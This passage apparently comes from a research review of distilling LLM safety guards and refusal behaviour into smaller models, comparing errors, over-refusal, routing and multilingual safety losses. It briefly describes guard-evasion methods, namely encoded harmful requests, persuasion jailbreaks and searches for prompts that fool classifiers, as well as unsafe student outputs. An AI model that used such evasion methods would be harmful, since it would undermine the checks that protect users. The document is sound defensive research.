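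| TextCNN | 4 million | 0.451 (0.420–0.479) | 0.502 (0.475–0.526) | 20.8% (17.7–24.5) |
| Word-counting baseline | – | 0.529 (0.499–0.553) | 0.533 (0.509–0.555) | 25.2% (21.7–28.5) |

On clean prompts, the teacher scores five to six points higher than the three largest students, but the intervals overlap slightly. On adversarial prompts, DistilBERT scores higher than the teacher, but the intervals overlap again, so the team concludes only that the best students match the teacher on adversarial text. Checking whether intervals overlap is a cautious test here, because all the models answered the same prompts. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would remove the variation in prompt difficulty and might show that some of these differences are real.

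MiniLM and DistilBERT have almost the same F1 score on the clean slice, but MiniLM flags twice as many harmless prompts. F1 can't reflect this difference because the slices used to compute it contain no harmless prompts, so the scores can be misleading. For example, the baseline, which counts words and letter sequences, beats every neural student on the clean slice but also flags a quarter of the harmless prompts.

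The 0.5-billion-parameter student has the lowest over-refusal rate of the models compared, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues present this as the one area where a small model does better. It clearly outperforms the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard, which flagged 11.5% of harmless prompts. But it raised 23 false alarms to the teacher's 29, a difference well within the margin of error. When the team was choosing a teacher, it also measured the Llama Guard model it selected at 6.8%, so two measurements of the teacher differ by more than the teacher and student do.

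If flagging a prompt under any category counts as blocking it, DistilBERT blocks 77.1% of the harmful prompts, more than the teacher (73.6%) or the 0.5-billion-parameter student (70.8%). But it also flags more harmless prompts than the teacher does. The teacher might produce similar results with a lower threshold, so a comparison at matched thresholds would show whether DistilBERT recognises harm better or just flags more prompts.

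### Which kinds of harm the students lose

The averages also conceal large differences between categories. These are the F1 scores on the clean slice:

| Category | Test prompts | Teacher | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
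| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
| Nonviolent crime | 100 | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 |

The two students have nearly equal averages but fall behind the teacher in different categories. The Qwen student's largest loss is on self-harm, where it scores 14 points below the teacher, while DistilBERT nearly matches the teacher. On harmful advice, the Qwen student matches the teacher and DistilBERT scores 11 points lower. Some of these differences could be chance, since these are two of the smallest categories. But a developer who needed to catch self-harm would have good reason to prefer DistilBERT despite the similar averages.

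The teacher and its students all do badly on harmful advice, with an F1 of only about 0.20 and recall of about 14% on the full test set. They mostly classify this advice as safe, because it doesn't sound harmful out of context, or as the crime it would assist. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category's definition, arguing that a failure shared by such different models is unlikely to come from their size. That explanation is plausible, but the shared failure is weak evidence for it. The students learned the category from the teacher's labels, so they would probably have inherited the teacher's weakness even if the definition had been clear.

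Training choices mattered too, especially how the team handled rare categories. Safe prompts made up 67.9% of the training data, while only about 1,300 prompts concerned self-harm. To stop the students from ignoring rare harms, the team multiplied the loss on each category's positive examples by a weight equal to the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, capped at 12. This made each positive self-harm example count roughly eight times as much.

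The team then trained the 4-million-parameter TextCNN without this rebalancing. Its macro-F1 on clean prompts fell from 0.422 to 0.251, and its F1 on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196. It caught 26.0% of harmful prompts instead of 48.7%. Over-refusal also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%, because the model classified more prompts of all kinds as safe. This was a single run on one of the weakest students, and scores vary somewhat between runs (the same architecture scored 0.451 in the main results), but the 17-point drop is far larger than that variation. It also fits the Qwen Team's finding that adding safe examples makes a guard more permissive. The mix of training examples can therefore change a student's safety boundary even when the teacher and its labels stay the same.

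The team stored the finished Qwen student's weights in 8 bits each to run it efficiently, and its macro-F1 on clean prompts fell from 0.503 to 0.467. The researchers attribute the drop to borderline prompts crossing the fixed threshold. The drop is about two-thirds as large as the gap between the teacher and the uncompressed student, so tests run before compression can miss much of the change that users will encounter.

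### How often teacher and student could disagree

The totals given earlier allow the Qwen student and its teacher to disagree on anywhere from 2.8% to 56% of harmful prompts. To see where these limits come from, let $m_T = 1{,}520$ and $m_S = 1{,}683$ be the numbers of harmful prompts that the teacher and the student missed, and $b$ the number that both missed. The models disagree whenever exactly one of them missed the prompt, so the number of disagreements is

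$$D = (m_T - b) + (m_S - b) = m_T + m_S - 2b$$

The totals give $m_T$ and $m_S$ but not $b$. The overlap can't exceed the smaller number of misses, so $b$ is at most 1,520. The smallest possible number of disagreements is then

$$D_{\min} = 1{,}520 + 1{,}683 - 2 \times 1{,}520 = 163$$

which is 2.8% of the 5,761 harmful prompts. The other extreme, $b = 0$, is possible because the misses add up to fewer than 5,761, and it gives

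$$D_{\max} = 1{,}520 + 1{,}683 = 3{,}203$$

or 55.6%. The same calculation for the 600 harmless prompts, with 29 and 23 false alarms, gives between 6 and 52 disagreements, or 1.0% to 8.7%.

The upper extreme is very unlikely. If the misses were unrelated, both models would miss about 444 of the same prompts and disagree on about 40% of the total. The real overlap should be larger, because some prompts are hard for any model and the student learned from this teacher. Even with a large overlap, the models could disagree on many prompts. If both missed 1,300 of the same prompts, the student would have caught 220 that the teacher missed and missed 383 that the teacher caught. They would disagree on 10.5% of harmful prompts, although their recall differs by less than three points. Publishing the number of prompts that both models missed would settle the question.

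### A student that beats its teacher on average

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) had already distilled the same 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard into DeBERTa, a 435-million-parameter encoder. They trained it on WildGuardMix and on synthetic data built from 100,000 harmful prompts generated by another language model. They paired each prompt with a refusal and with a harmful reply, and also kept it alone, so that the student would learn to judge prompts as well as whole exchanges. The teacher labelled all three versions.

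The finished student had a higher average F1 than its teacher, 0.736 against 0.708, but the average combines large changes in opposite directions:

| Test set | Teacher | Student without synthetic data | Student with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.806 | 0.709 | 0.724 |
| ToxicChat | 0.486 | 0.612 | 0.628 |
| HarmBench | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.833 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.685 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
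| Average | 0.708 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

The student lost eight points on OpenAI Moderation, a set of prompts labelled under OpenAI's content policy, and gained 14 on ToxicChat. The average size of the change, whether a gain or a loss, was eight points, almost three times the net gain. A second set of results in the paper's appendix gives the teacher slightly different scores, but the pattern is the same. A developer who replaced this teacher with its student would get a guard that behaves quite differently, and it would be better or worse depending on which test set the incoming prompts most resembled.

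The student could beat its teacher because it also trained on WildGuardMix's own harm labels, which Lee and colleagues weighted equally with the teacher's output in the loss. Even without synthetic data, the student's average was higher than the teacher's. Its gain on WildGuardMix is unsurprising, since it had trained on data from the same collection.

Lee and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds. On OpenAI Moderation, the student scores 0.879 and the teacher 0.887, so they rank prompts almost equally well. Most of the student's eight-point loss in F1 therefore seems to come from where the threshold falls on its scores, and adjusting the threshold might recover much of the loss. The student that had never seen a handwritten 3 had a similar problem. On ToxicChat, however, the student scores 0.755 and the teacher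 0.482, so the student is better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones.

In a further, more direct test of agreement, the researchers trained a program to write prompts that the student would score as harmful, and then had the teacher score 1,024 of them. The teacher's average harmfulness score was 0.82 out of 1. When they repeated this with two older toxicity classifiers in place of the student, the teacher's average was 0.00, because the program had found text that fooled only those classifiers. The student's scores therefore matched its teacher's closely enough to withstand a deliberate search for mismatches. But the search looked only for prompts that the student flags and the teacher might pass, and the greater danger is a prompt that the teacher flags and the student passes.

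Neither the teacher nor the student could reliably recognise harmful requests written as numerical character codes. After the researchers trained both on examples, the student detected most of these requests, but the teacher still could not do so reliably.

### Why new prompts helped

Lee and colleagues argue that a small student easily overfits a limited set of harmful prompts and then fails on unfamiliar ones. When they grouped the prompts by meaning, the original training data formed 65 clusters, while the original and synthetic data together formed 332. The new clusters gave the student examples of the teacher's decisions on kinds of requests that the original data did not cover.

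The results support this, although synthetic data raised average F1 by less than a point, about as much as scores varied between runs. The average area under the precision–recall curve rose more clearly, from 0.796 to 0.836, and by nine points on OpenAI Moderation, which wasn't used in training. It didn't rise on WildGuardMix, where the test prompts resemble the training prompts, so extra variety helps less. Swapping, inserting and deleting words in existing prompts helped less than synthetic data and lowered average F1, presumably because it only reworded the same requests.

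The benefit of extra data shrank as the synthetic set approached 100,000 prompts, probably because the generator had begun to repeat itself. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that adding data alone had little effect on the ToxicChat performance of a different guard, which had 300 million parameters. That work then added data cleaning and adversarial training.

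Lee and colleagues trained DeBERTa students of four sizes on the same synthetic data, and size still affected performance. The smallest, with 71 million parameters, scored four points below the largest on HarmBench but almost 20 points below it on ToxicChat. Architecture also mattered. A Qwen student with 494 million parameters did worse on average than a DeBERTa student with 184 million.

### Larger losses on unfamiliar prompts

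Later work also finds that small guards stay closer to their teachers' performance on familiar test data than on new data. Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, distilled a 395-million-parameter guard into one with 149 million. Before classifying a prompt, both look up similar labelled examples in a database that the operator can update. On the two test sets drawn from the same sources as the training data, the student's F1 was on average 0.003 below the teacher's. The student did worse on all eight other test sets, by an average of 0.012. These losses are small, but the student was still more than a third of its teacher's size.

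The contrast is sharper in Prem's *MiniGuard-v0.1*, a company's report on its own 0.6-billion-parameter guard. The model reached 99.5% of the macro-F1 of Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron guard on a standard benchmark, but only 91.1% on production data with edge cases it hadn't seen in training. The report describes Nemotron as the teacher in one place but says elsewhere that the training explanations came from a different model, so these results don't cleanly measure distillation loss. They do show how much a benchmark can understate the gap between a small guard and a large one.

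Prem also found that the benchmark was a poor guide to which changes improved results on production data. The company generated about 1,200 examples around words such as "shoot" and "destroy", which appear in both harmful and harmless requests. Adding these examples raised the benchmark score by 0.7 points and the production score by 1.6. Averaging the weights of three versions saved during training gave the largest production gain, 5.1 points, but lowered the benchmark score by 0.1.

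The Qwen Team's 0.6-billion-parameter guard averages 88.1 across seven English prompt benchmarks, and its 8-billion-parameter guard averages 90.0. The gap is wider on Prem's production data, where the two models reach 72.1% and 82.1% of Nemotron's score, a difference of ten percentage points compared with about two points on the benchmarks.

A larger guard doesn't always handle new inputs better, though. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested guards on harmful tasks for AI agents, each split into steps that look harmless on their own. Even when given all the steps, the three sizes of Qwen guard detected only 15.3% to 16.6% of the tasks. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is training data, not model size. If that is right, a distilled guard could agree closely with its teacher on such tasks because both miss most of them.

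### When the labels themselves are in dispute

A student can also learn from several teachers. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) collected 563,216 exchanges between users and chat models and used seven automated judges to label each reply as harmful or not. They then trained encoders with 150 and 400 million parameters on the judges' majority vote. The judges often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

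The smaller encoder had an F1 of 0.547 on a separate test set and 0.800 on the part of that set where the judges largely agreed. Jeon and colleagues conclude that noisy labels limit the encoder's performance more than its design does. Some of the test labels may well be wrong, because they describe the original prompts rather than the replies the encoder had to classify. But part of the improvement comes from removing the disputed cases, which are also the hardest. Many of them are likely to be borderline, with no answer that every policy would accept as correct.

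The researchers also tried removing training examples that the judges disagreed on, which discarded 45% of the data. This raised the smaller encoder's F1 on the clear test cases from 0.800 to 0.853. But it could weaken the safety boundary, because the student has to generalize to disputed cases from easier ones.

Size again changed the balance between misses and false alarms. The 150-million-parameter encoder missed 42.2% of harmful cases, compared with 14.6% for the 400-million-parameter encoder. But the larger model flagged almost three times as many replies, and its precision was 30%, compared with 52% for the smaller one. Jeon and colleagues recommend using such encoders as a low-compute first filter that passes harder cases to a larger model.

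## Where a small guard and a large guard disagree

The totals for the CPU guards could not show how many harmful prompts both teacher and student missed. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to work this out for another pair, the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. The team, which includes several of HarmAug's developers, wanted to run the small guard on every input and call the large one only where it would help. To do this, they had to find the inputs that the large guard gets right and the small one gets wrong.

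### How Meta made the small guard

*SafeRoute* presents its small guards as distilled models, but Meta did not distil this one from the 8B guard. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) explain in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* that Meta made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B, a general pretrained language model, on labelled safety data. Meta did use distillation earlier, when pretraining Llama 3.2 1B. According to the *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card, the pretraining targets included logits from the general 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models. Those logits taught the model to predict text, not to reproduce a guard's safety boundary. The disagreements between the two guards therefore show a gap between a small and a large model, and can't be read as a loss caused by distillation.

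Meta did distil a separate version for phones, called INT4. Its engineers cut the model from 16 layers to 12, stored its weights in 4 bits each and trained it to match the 8B guard's logits. On Meta's internal test, distillation raised F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The model card, Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B* (2024), compares all three guards on the internal English test and on XSTest:

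| Guard | F1, English | False-positive rate, English | F1, XSTest | False-positive rate, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.939 | 4.0% | 0.884 | 4.4% |
| 1B | 0.899 | 9.0% | 0.821 | 6.8% |
| 1B-INT4 (distilled) | 0.904 | 8.4% | 0.737 | 15.2% |

The distilled guard does slightly better than the ordinary 1B guard on the English test, but it raises more than twice as many false alarms on XSTest, where the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. If Meta used all 250 safe prompts, that is 38 false alarms, against 17 for the ordinary 1B and 11 for the 8B. Pruning and 4-bit storage are more likely to be the cause than distillation, which helped on the internal test, but Meta gives no XSTest score for an undistilled INT4 guard, which would show whether they are.

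### Item by item on WildGuardMix

Lee and colleagues ran the ordinary 1B guard and the 8B guard on 1,689 exchanges from WildGuardMix, 282 of them with harmful replies. The small guard's F1 was 0.670 and the large guard's was 0.709. An ideal combination, which uses the large guard only on the 5.27% of items where it is right and the small one is wrong, reached 0.815. Nobody could deploy this combination, because it needs the correct label to choose between the guards, but its precision and recall reveal how the two sets of errors overlap:

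| | Harmful replies | Harmless replies | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both guards right | 153 | 1,303 | 1,456 |
| Only the large guard right | 22 | 67 | 89 |
| Only the small guard right | 34 | 15 | 49 |
| Both guards wrong | 73 | 22 | 95 |

Replacing the small guard with the large one everywhere fixes 89 errors and introduces 49 new ones. An ideal combination, which uses whichever guard is right when they disagree, would fix the same 89 and introduce none. It would therefore make 89 fewer errors than the small guard and 49 fewer than the large one.

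The guards disagree on 138 items, or 8.2%. On harmful replies alone they disagree on 56 of 282, about 20%, although the small guard's recall is only four points higher. A developer who switched from the large guard to the small one would catch 12 more harmful replies in total but miss 22 that the large guard caught.

The small guard flags 276 items and the large one flags 212, including 37 that the small guard passes. A different threshold would not make the two agree, because they rank the items differently. If they ranked them in the same order, the small guard would flag all 212 items that the large one does.

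Most of the large guard's advantage comes from harmless items, where it avoids 67 of the small guard's false alarms. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about killing someone in *Hitman*, a video game in which the player is a hired assassin. The question sounds much like a request for help with a murder, so a guard that reacts mainly to violent wording will flag it, while one that recognises the game can let it pass.

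The 0.815 probably overstates the guards' combined ability. With only two possible verdicts, one guard is right whenever they disagree, so the ideal combination is correct on every disagreement by construction. Its score would improve even if both guards gave random verdicts on ambiguous items. The labels are also uncertain. For the test set in *WildGuard*, three people judged each exchange and the majority view became the label, but their agreement on whether a reply was harmful was only 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect. People may also disagree on some of the 138 items where the guards disagree.

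The team also paired the small guard with Granite Guardian, an 8-billion-parameter guard from IBM. By the same calculation, the small guard disagrees with the larger Llama guard on about 12.5% of 1,699 WildGuardMix prompts without replies, and with Granite Guardian on about 24%. Meta aligned both Llama guards with the same list of hazards, which may explain much of the difference.

### A formatting error that could pass for a disagreement

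All these figures come from a corrected version of *SafeRoute*, dated December 2026. After someone outside the team reported a problem with the input format, Lee and colleagues fixed two faults in how their code presented text to the small guard and reran every experiment.

One fault affected prompts that had no reply. When a batch contained both lone prompts and full exchanges, the code gave each lone prompt the reply "None", and the small guard classified that reply instead of the prompt. About 70% of the training examples were lone prompts, so the error reached most of the data that the team used to teach its router when to call the large guard. The small guard would probably call "None" safe, however dangerous the prompt. If the large guard, which received the correct input, flagged the prompt, the training data would wrongly record a hard case that the small guard had failed to understand.

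The other fault was a duplicated marker at the start of each text. Removing the duplicate lowered the small guard's average F1 across six test sets from 0.680 to 0.672, with most of the drop coming from ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. That drop is about a tenth of the corrected gap between the guards. Since the faulty format had made the small guard look better, a developer can't assume that formatting errors always lower scores.

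The main conclusions still held after the correction. But both faults affected only one of the two guards, so a formatting problem could look like a difference in safety boundaries. Comparing the complete text each model receives, including the markers the software adds, would catch such faults before anyone counts disagreements.

### Why the small guard's uncertainty is a poor guide

The obvious way to choose inputs for the large guard is to send those on which the small guard is least sure. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, show why this can fail. Let $c_S(x)$ and $c_L(x)$ be the probabilities that the small and the large model classify input $x$ correctly, and let $k$ be the cost of calling the large one, measured on the same scale as an error. They prove that the best rule is to call the large model when

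$$c_L(x) - c_S(x) > k$$

Uncertainty routing uses only $c_S$. Suppose the small guard has a 55% chance of being right on each of two prompts, while the large guard has a 95% chance on the first and 55% on the second. Only the first is worth sending to the large guard, but the small guard is equally uncertain about both. If the large model were equally reliable on every input, uncertainty would be enough. Jitkrittum and colleagues find that it falls short when the large model is good at only some kinds of input, when labels are noisy, and when inputs differ from the training data, all of which can occur in harm detection.

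Lee and colleagues therefore trained a router, a small classifier that predicts whether the small guard will get an input wrong and the large one will get it right. The router uses the small guard's internal representation of the last token, which the guard has already computed to reach its verdict, so it adds little computation. The team scored it by routing F1, which combines precision (the share of inputs sent to the large guard that needed it) and recall (the share of inputs needing the large guard that were sent). The router averaged 0.50, compared with 0.35 for routing by the small guard's uncertainty.

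The effect on safety was smaller than one would expect from those figures. Averaged across the six test sets, harm-detection F1 was about 0.739 with uncertainty routing and 0.755 with the learned router. Features from two earlier layers of the small guard improved routing F1 but lowered harm-detection F1, because the router sent only 11% to 12% of inputs to the large guard instead of 19.7%. Routing F1 is therefore a poor target on its own.

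*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage on a related task, detecting high-stakes conversations. Its monitor takes little compute and reads a chat model's internal activations, while a 27-billion-parameter model serves as the expert. The monitor confidently rated one conversation about damaging someone's car as low-stakes. Uncertainty routing kept that wrong verdict, but a second classifier, trained to predict how much the expert would help, sent the conversation to the expert. With at most 35% of inputs going to the expert, routing by predicted benefit was 2.8 points more accurate than routing by uncertainty. The predictions were still rough, with a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the expert's actual benefit.

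Other evidence suggests that a small guard's uncertainty can work well enough for deciding when to consult a large one. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tested 18 guards on ten benchmarks and first adjusted their scores so that their confidence matched their accuracy. A cascade from a 2-billion to an 8-billion-parameter guard then came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy at 55% lower cost. In *SafeRoute*, which used different guards, one such adjustment saved much less. It matched the large guard on WildGuardMix prompts but took 85% of its time. A developer who only wants to preserve the large guard's average accuracy may not need a trained router.

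### What routing recovers and what it costs

The system with the learned router took about half as long as running the large guard on every input. On the WildGuardMix prompts, the small guard took 11 seconds, the large guard 51 and the routed system 25. The router sent only 19.7% of inputs to the large guard, but the time didn't fall in proportion because the small guard still processed every input. The routed system's average F1 was 0.755, about the same as the large guard's 0.750 and well above the small guard's 0.672.

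On the 1,689 exchanges, routing raised F1 from 0.670 to 0.731, less than half of the possible gain. False alarms fell from 89 to about 34, but the routed system caught about 182 harmful replies, five fewer than the small guard alone. When the router sends an item to the large guard, the large guard's verdict replaces the small guard's, even if the small guard was right. Flagging everything that either guard flags would catch 209 harmful replies, but it would also raise 104 false alarms and require running both guards on every item. Which errors matter more is a policy decision for the developer, and F1 doesn't settle it.

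The need for the large guard also varied with the input. On ToxicChat, only 22% of the small guard's flags were correct, compared with 47% of the large guard's. Among the jailbreak attacks in HarmBench, the large guard was needed most often for those that use persuasion. It was rarely needed for a well-known automated attack, perhaps because the small guard had been trained on many examples of that attack.

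A routing threshold that works in development may not work on new inputs. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guards tend to be overconfident and that their confidence is especially unreliable under attack. A small guard that is overconfident in its wrong answers will keep inputs that it should pass to the large guard. New inputs can also make a guard defer too often. *UniGuard* (2026) set a threshold at which a 0.6-billion-parameter guard would decide at least 80% of development items itself. On three other benchmarks, the guard decided only about 40%, so it would have passed on about 60% of inputs instead of the planned 20% or less. With extra training to make its confidence more accurate, it decided about 75%.

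Pona and colleagues offer a way to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. In their tests, a threshold that met an 80% accuracy target on past data missed it on new data in 43.6% of trials. Their method missed it in 5.6%, but sent 45% of inputs to the expert instead of 21%, and in a third of trials it found no threshold it could certify. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data, so it doesn't cover a new language or style of attack.

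The learned router depends on its training data in the same way. Lee and colleagues trained it on WildGuardMix and added paraphrases of each example. One paraphrase per example helped, but more added little, probably because they were too similar. The router overfitted severely when it used features from a separate text encoder instead of the small guard. Using the large guard's representations improved accuracy but made the system slower than running the large guard alone.

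The routed system beat the large guard on both WildGuardMix tests but scored lower on OpenAI Moderation (0.765 against 0.789) and XSTest (0.891 against 0.904). Lee and colleagues warn that the router may pick the wrong guard if its training data don't cover the boundary between easy and hard inputs. A developer who relies on routing to handle borderline requests therefore has to collect such requests first and run both guards on them to find where the large one helps.

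## Copying a safer model's refusals into three small models

A guard model only has to label a request, but a chat model has to decide whether to refuse and then write the refusal. Zhang and colleagues tried to teach this to three small chat models by training them on the replies of a safer one, OpenAI's o1-mini. On their test, o1-mini gave harmful answers to 3.1% of harmful requests, a lower rate than any of the students before training. After training, two students gave harmful answers more often, and the third was about as unsafe as before.

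### How the students learned from o1-mini

The training prompts came from XSafety, a dataset that Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) built for *All Languages Matter*. It covers 14 safety issues, with 200 prompts for each, in ten languages. Many of the prompts ask for something harmful, but some don't call for a refusal. One group is multiple-choice questions about physical safety, such as whether to keep warm with antifreeze or a blanket. Another includes statements like "I feel like my life has no meaning", to which a bare refusal would be a poor reply.

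Zhang and colleagues trained three existing chat models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B) to reproduce o1-mini's replies to 28,190 of these prompts, with two passes over the data.

The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each of the model's weight matrices $W_0$, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and adds their product:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

At the chosen rank of 16, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million frozen weights and about 131,000 trainable ones. Overall, training updated about 0.5% of the students' parameters.

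For the test, the researchers used MultiJail, which Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. It contains 315 harmful requests in English, which native speakers translated into nine other languages. Only English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali also appear in the training data, so six of the ten test languages were absent from it. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judged each answer to be safe, unsafe or invalid, meaning that it was unnatural or irrelevant. These are the unsafe-response rates:

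| Model | All ten languages | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | Arabic, Korean, Thai | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, before | 12.5% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, after | 13.9% | 9.2% | 13.8% | 20.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, before | 5.0% | 2.9% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, after | 21.6% | 16.9% | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 5.7% | 2.7% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
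| Qwen3-8B, after | 8.3% | 4.4% | 7.9% | 14.1% |

The table shows one run per student, and for Llama and Gemma it was the worst of several. Gemma's rate averaged 19.7% over five runs and Qwen's averaged 8.6%, so both increases are much larger than the variation between runs. Llama's four runs averaged 12.4% (the paper prints 12.7%), almost exactly its starting rate, and its apparent increase isn't statistically significant.

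Llama's share of invalid answers also changed. It was about 10% before training, then fell to about 7% in the run shown in the table but rose to 16% or 17% in the other three. An invalid answer counts as not unsafe, so a model can lower its unsafe-response rate by producing more nonsense. Among intelligible answers only, Llama's unsafe-response rate was 13.9% before training and between 14.1% and 15.0% in the four runs afterwards. The change is still small, but it's no longer an improvement in any run.

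### How much the judge could be wrong

To check GPT-4o's labels, Zhang and colleagues had people label 300 of the trained students' answers. The people labeled 136 unsafe and GPT-4o labeled 150, which the researchers describe as a discrepancy of under 5%. But that figure compares only the totals, and the people and GPT-4o could have disagreed on anywhere from 14 to 286 answers. Deng and colleagues provide better evidence that this kind of judging works. They compared GPT-4's labels with human ones answer by answer and found chance-corrected agreement of 0.86, although the answers came from an older model.

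The 300 answers also can't have been a random sample, because GPT-4o labelled half of them unsafe, compared with 8% to 22% of the students' answers in the full test. If it overcounts unsafe answers by a tenth in the full test too, Gemma's average would fall from 19.7% to about 17.9%, still more than three times its starting rate. Qwen's would fall from 8.6% to 7.8%, closer to its original 5.7%. The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, judge Llama's answers. The share it labelled unsafe was broadly similar to GPT-4o's, differing by 1.9 percentage points.

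If GPT-4o is an equally harsh judge before and after training, its harshness should have little effect on the comparison. The effect would be larger if it were harsher on some styles of answer than on others. A careful discussion of a dangerous topic is harder to classify than a one-line refusal, so a student model that learned to write such discussions could look less safe than it is.

### Swahili, Javanese and the other languages

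Before training, 87% of Qwen's replies in Swahili and 7.6% in Javanese were invalid. Training on o1-mini's replies reduced invalid answers by about 10%, although neither language was in the training data. Unsafe answers rose as invalid ones fell. Roughly two-thirds of Qwen's overall increase in unsafe answers came from Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

Qwen was therefore more dangerous in these languages after training, but it hadn't necessarily forgotten how to refuse in them. A model that produces nonsense can't give useful instructions for a crime, so Qwen's low unsafe-response rate in Swahili before training was weak evidence of a safety boundary. Improving its Swahili may have revealed that it never had one in that language.

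By contrast, Llama's unsafe-response rate fell by about three points in both Swahili and Javanese. In Javanese, the number of invalid answers also halved, while safe answers rose by 77%. Zhang and colleagues infer from the contrast with Qwen that the effect depends on what a model could do beforehand. They may be right, but the evidence for Llama is thin. The breakdown by language seems to come from the run in the table, the only one of the four in which Llama's invalid answers fell overall, so the gain in Javanese might not appear in the other runs.

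Training on a language didn't reliably prevent losses in that language, either. Llama's average for the three lowest-resource languages (those with the least text online) barely moved even though Swahili and Javanese improved, so Bengali, the third language and one included in the training data, must have got worse by five to seven points. Gemma deteriorated by at least 14 points in every group of languages, so the shift to unseen languages can't be the main reason for its losses. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks and reports that combined scores often hide differences like these.

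### Removing the boundary replies

The study's most important experiment concerns o1-mini's replies. Many were plain refusals, but others discussed the sensitive topic at length without giving harmful help. Zhang and colleagues suspected that these longer replies made the small models less safe, because earlier work, including *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), had found that small sets of harmless training examples could badly weaken a model's safety.

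They had another model, Gemma-3-12B, sort the replies. It labelled 57.2% as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" replies, which are safe but close to harmful ones. The remaining 9.7% fitted neither description. The researchers then trained the students again on the simple refusals alone. They also tested mathematics before and after training, using the GSM8K set of school word problems:

| Student | Unsafe: before | Unsafe: all replies | Unsafe: simple only | Maths: before | Maths: all replies | Maths: simple only |
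|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

All three students gave far fewer unsafe answers than in any of their runs on the full data. Llama and Qwen also gave fewer than they had originally, but Gemma still gave more than twice as many as it had originally.

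It is less clear that the boundary replies were responsible. Removing them and the "neither" group cut the training set from 28,190 examples to 16,115, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on 16,115 random examples. The students may have done better partly because they trained less. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the researchers also varied training from one to five passes through the full data and still found either similar increases in unsafe answers or more invalid ones. A single pass through the full data involves fewer examples than two passes through the simple refusals.

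The "neither" group is a more serious complication. It included irrelevant or incoherent replies and any in which o1-mini complied with a harmful request. Training on compliant replies directly teaches a student to do what it should refuse, and the simple-refusal run dropped this whole group along with the boundary replies. Dropping each group separately would show which one affected the results.

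The nuance itself may also have been harmless, and the damage may have come from prompts that o1-mini answered but the student would have refused. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that training a model to answer harmless requests it initially refused can also weaken its refusal of harmful ones. If so, a careful reply to a prompt the student already answered would do little harm. Running the original students on the training prompts would separate the two explanations by showing where o1-mini's reply replaced a refusal.

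Two of the published examples illustrate how the students went wrong. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini mentioned motorways and employment but concluded that they couldn't be separated from a genocidal regime. The Gemma student began in much the same tone but then listed his ideas. It had picked up the teacher's willingness to discuss the subject without the judgement that kept the reply safe. When asked in Korean about sending anthrax by post, o1-mini flatly refused, while the Llama student gave the sender safety precautions. The teacher's refusal had no nuance for Llama to misunderstand, so any influence from the teacher's boundary replies must have come from its replies to other prompts.

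### Safer, or only more likely to refuse

MultiJail contains only harmful requests, so it can't be used to measure over-refusal, and Zhang and colleagues did not test for it separately. Llama's fall to 5.9% could therefore mean that it had learned to recognise harm better, or that it was refusing more requests in general, including many harmless ones.

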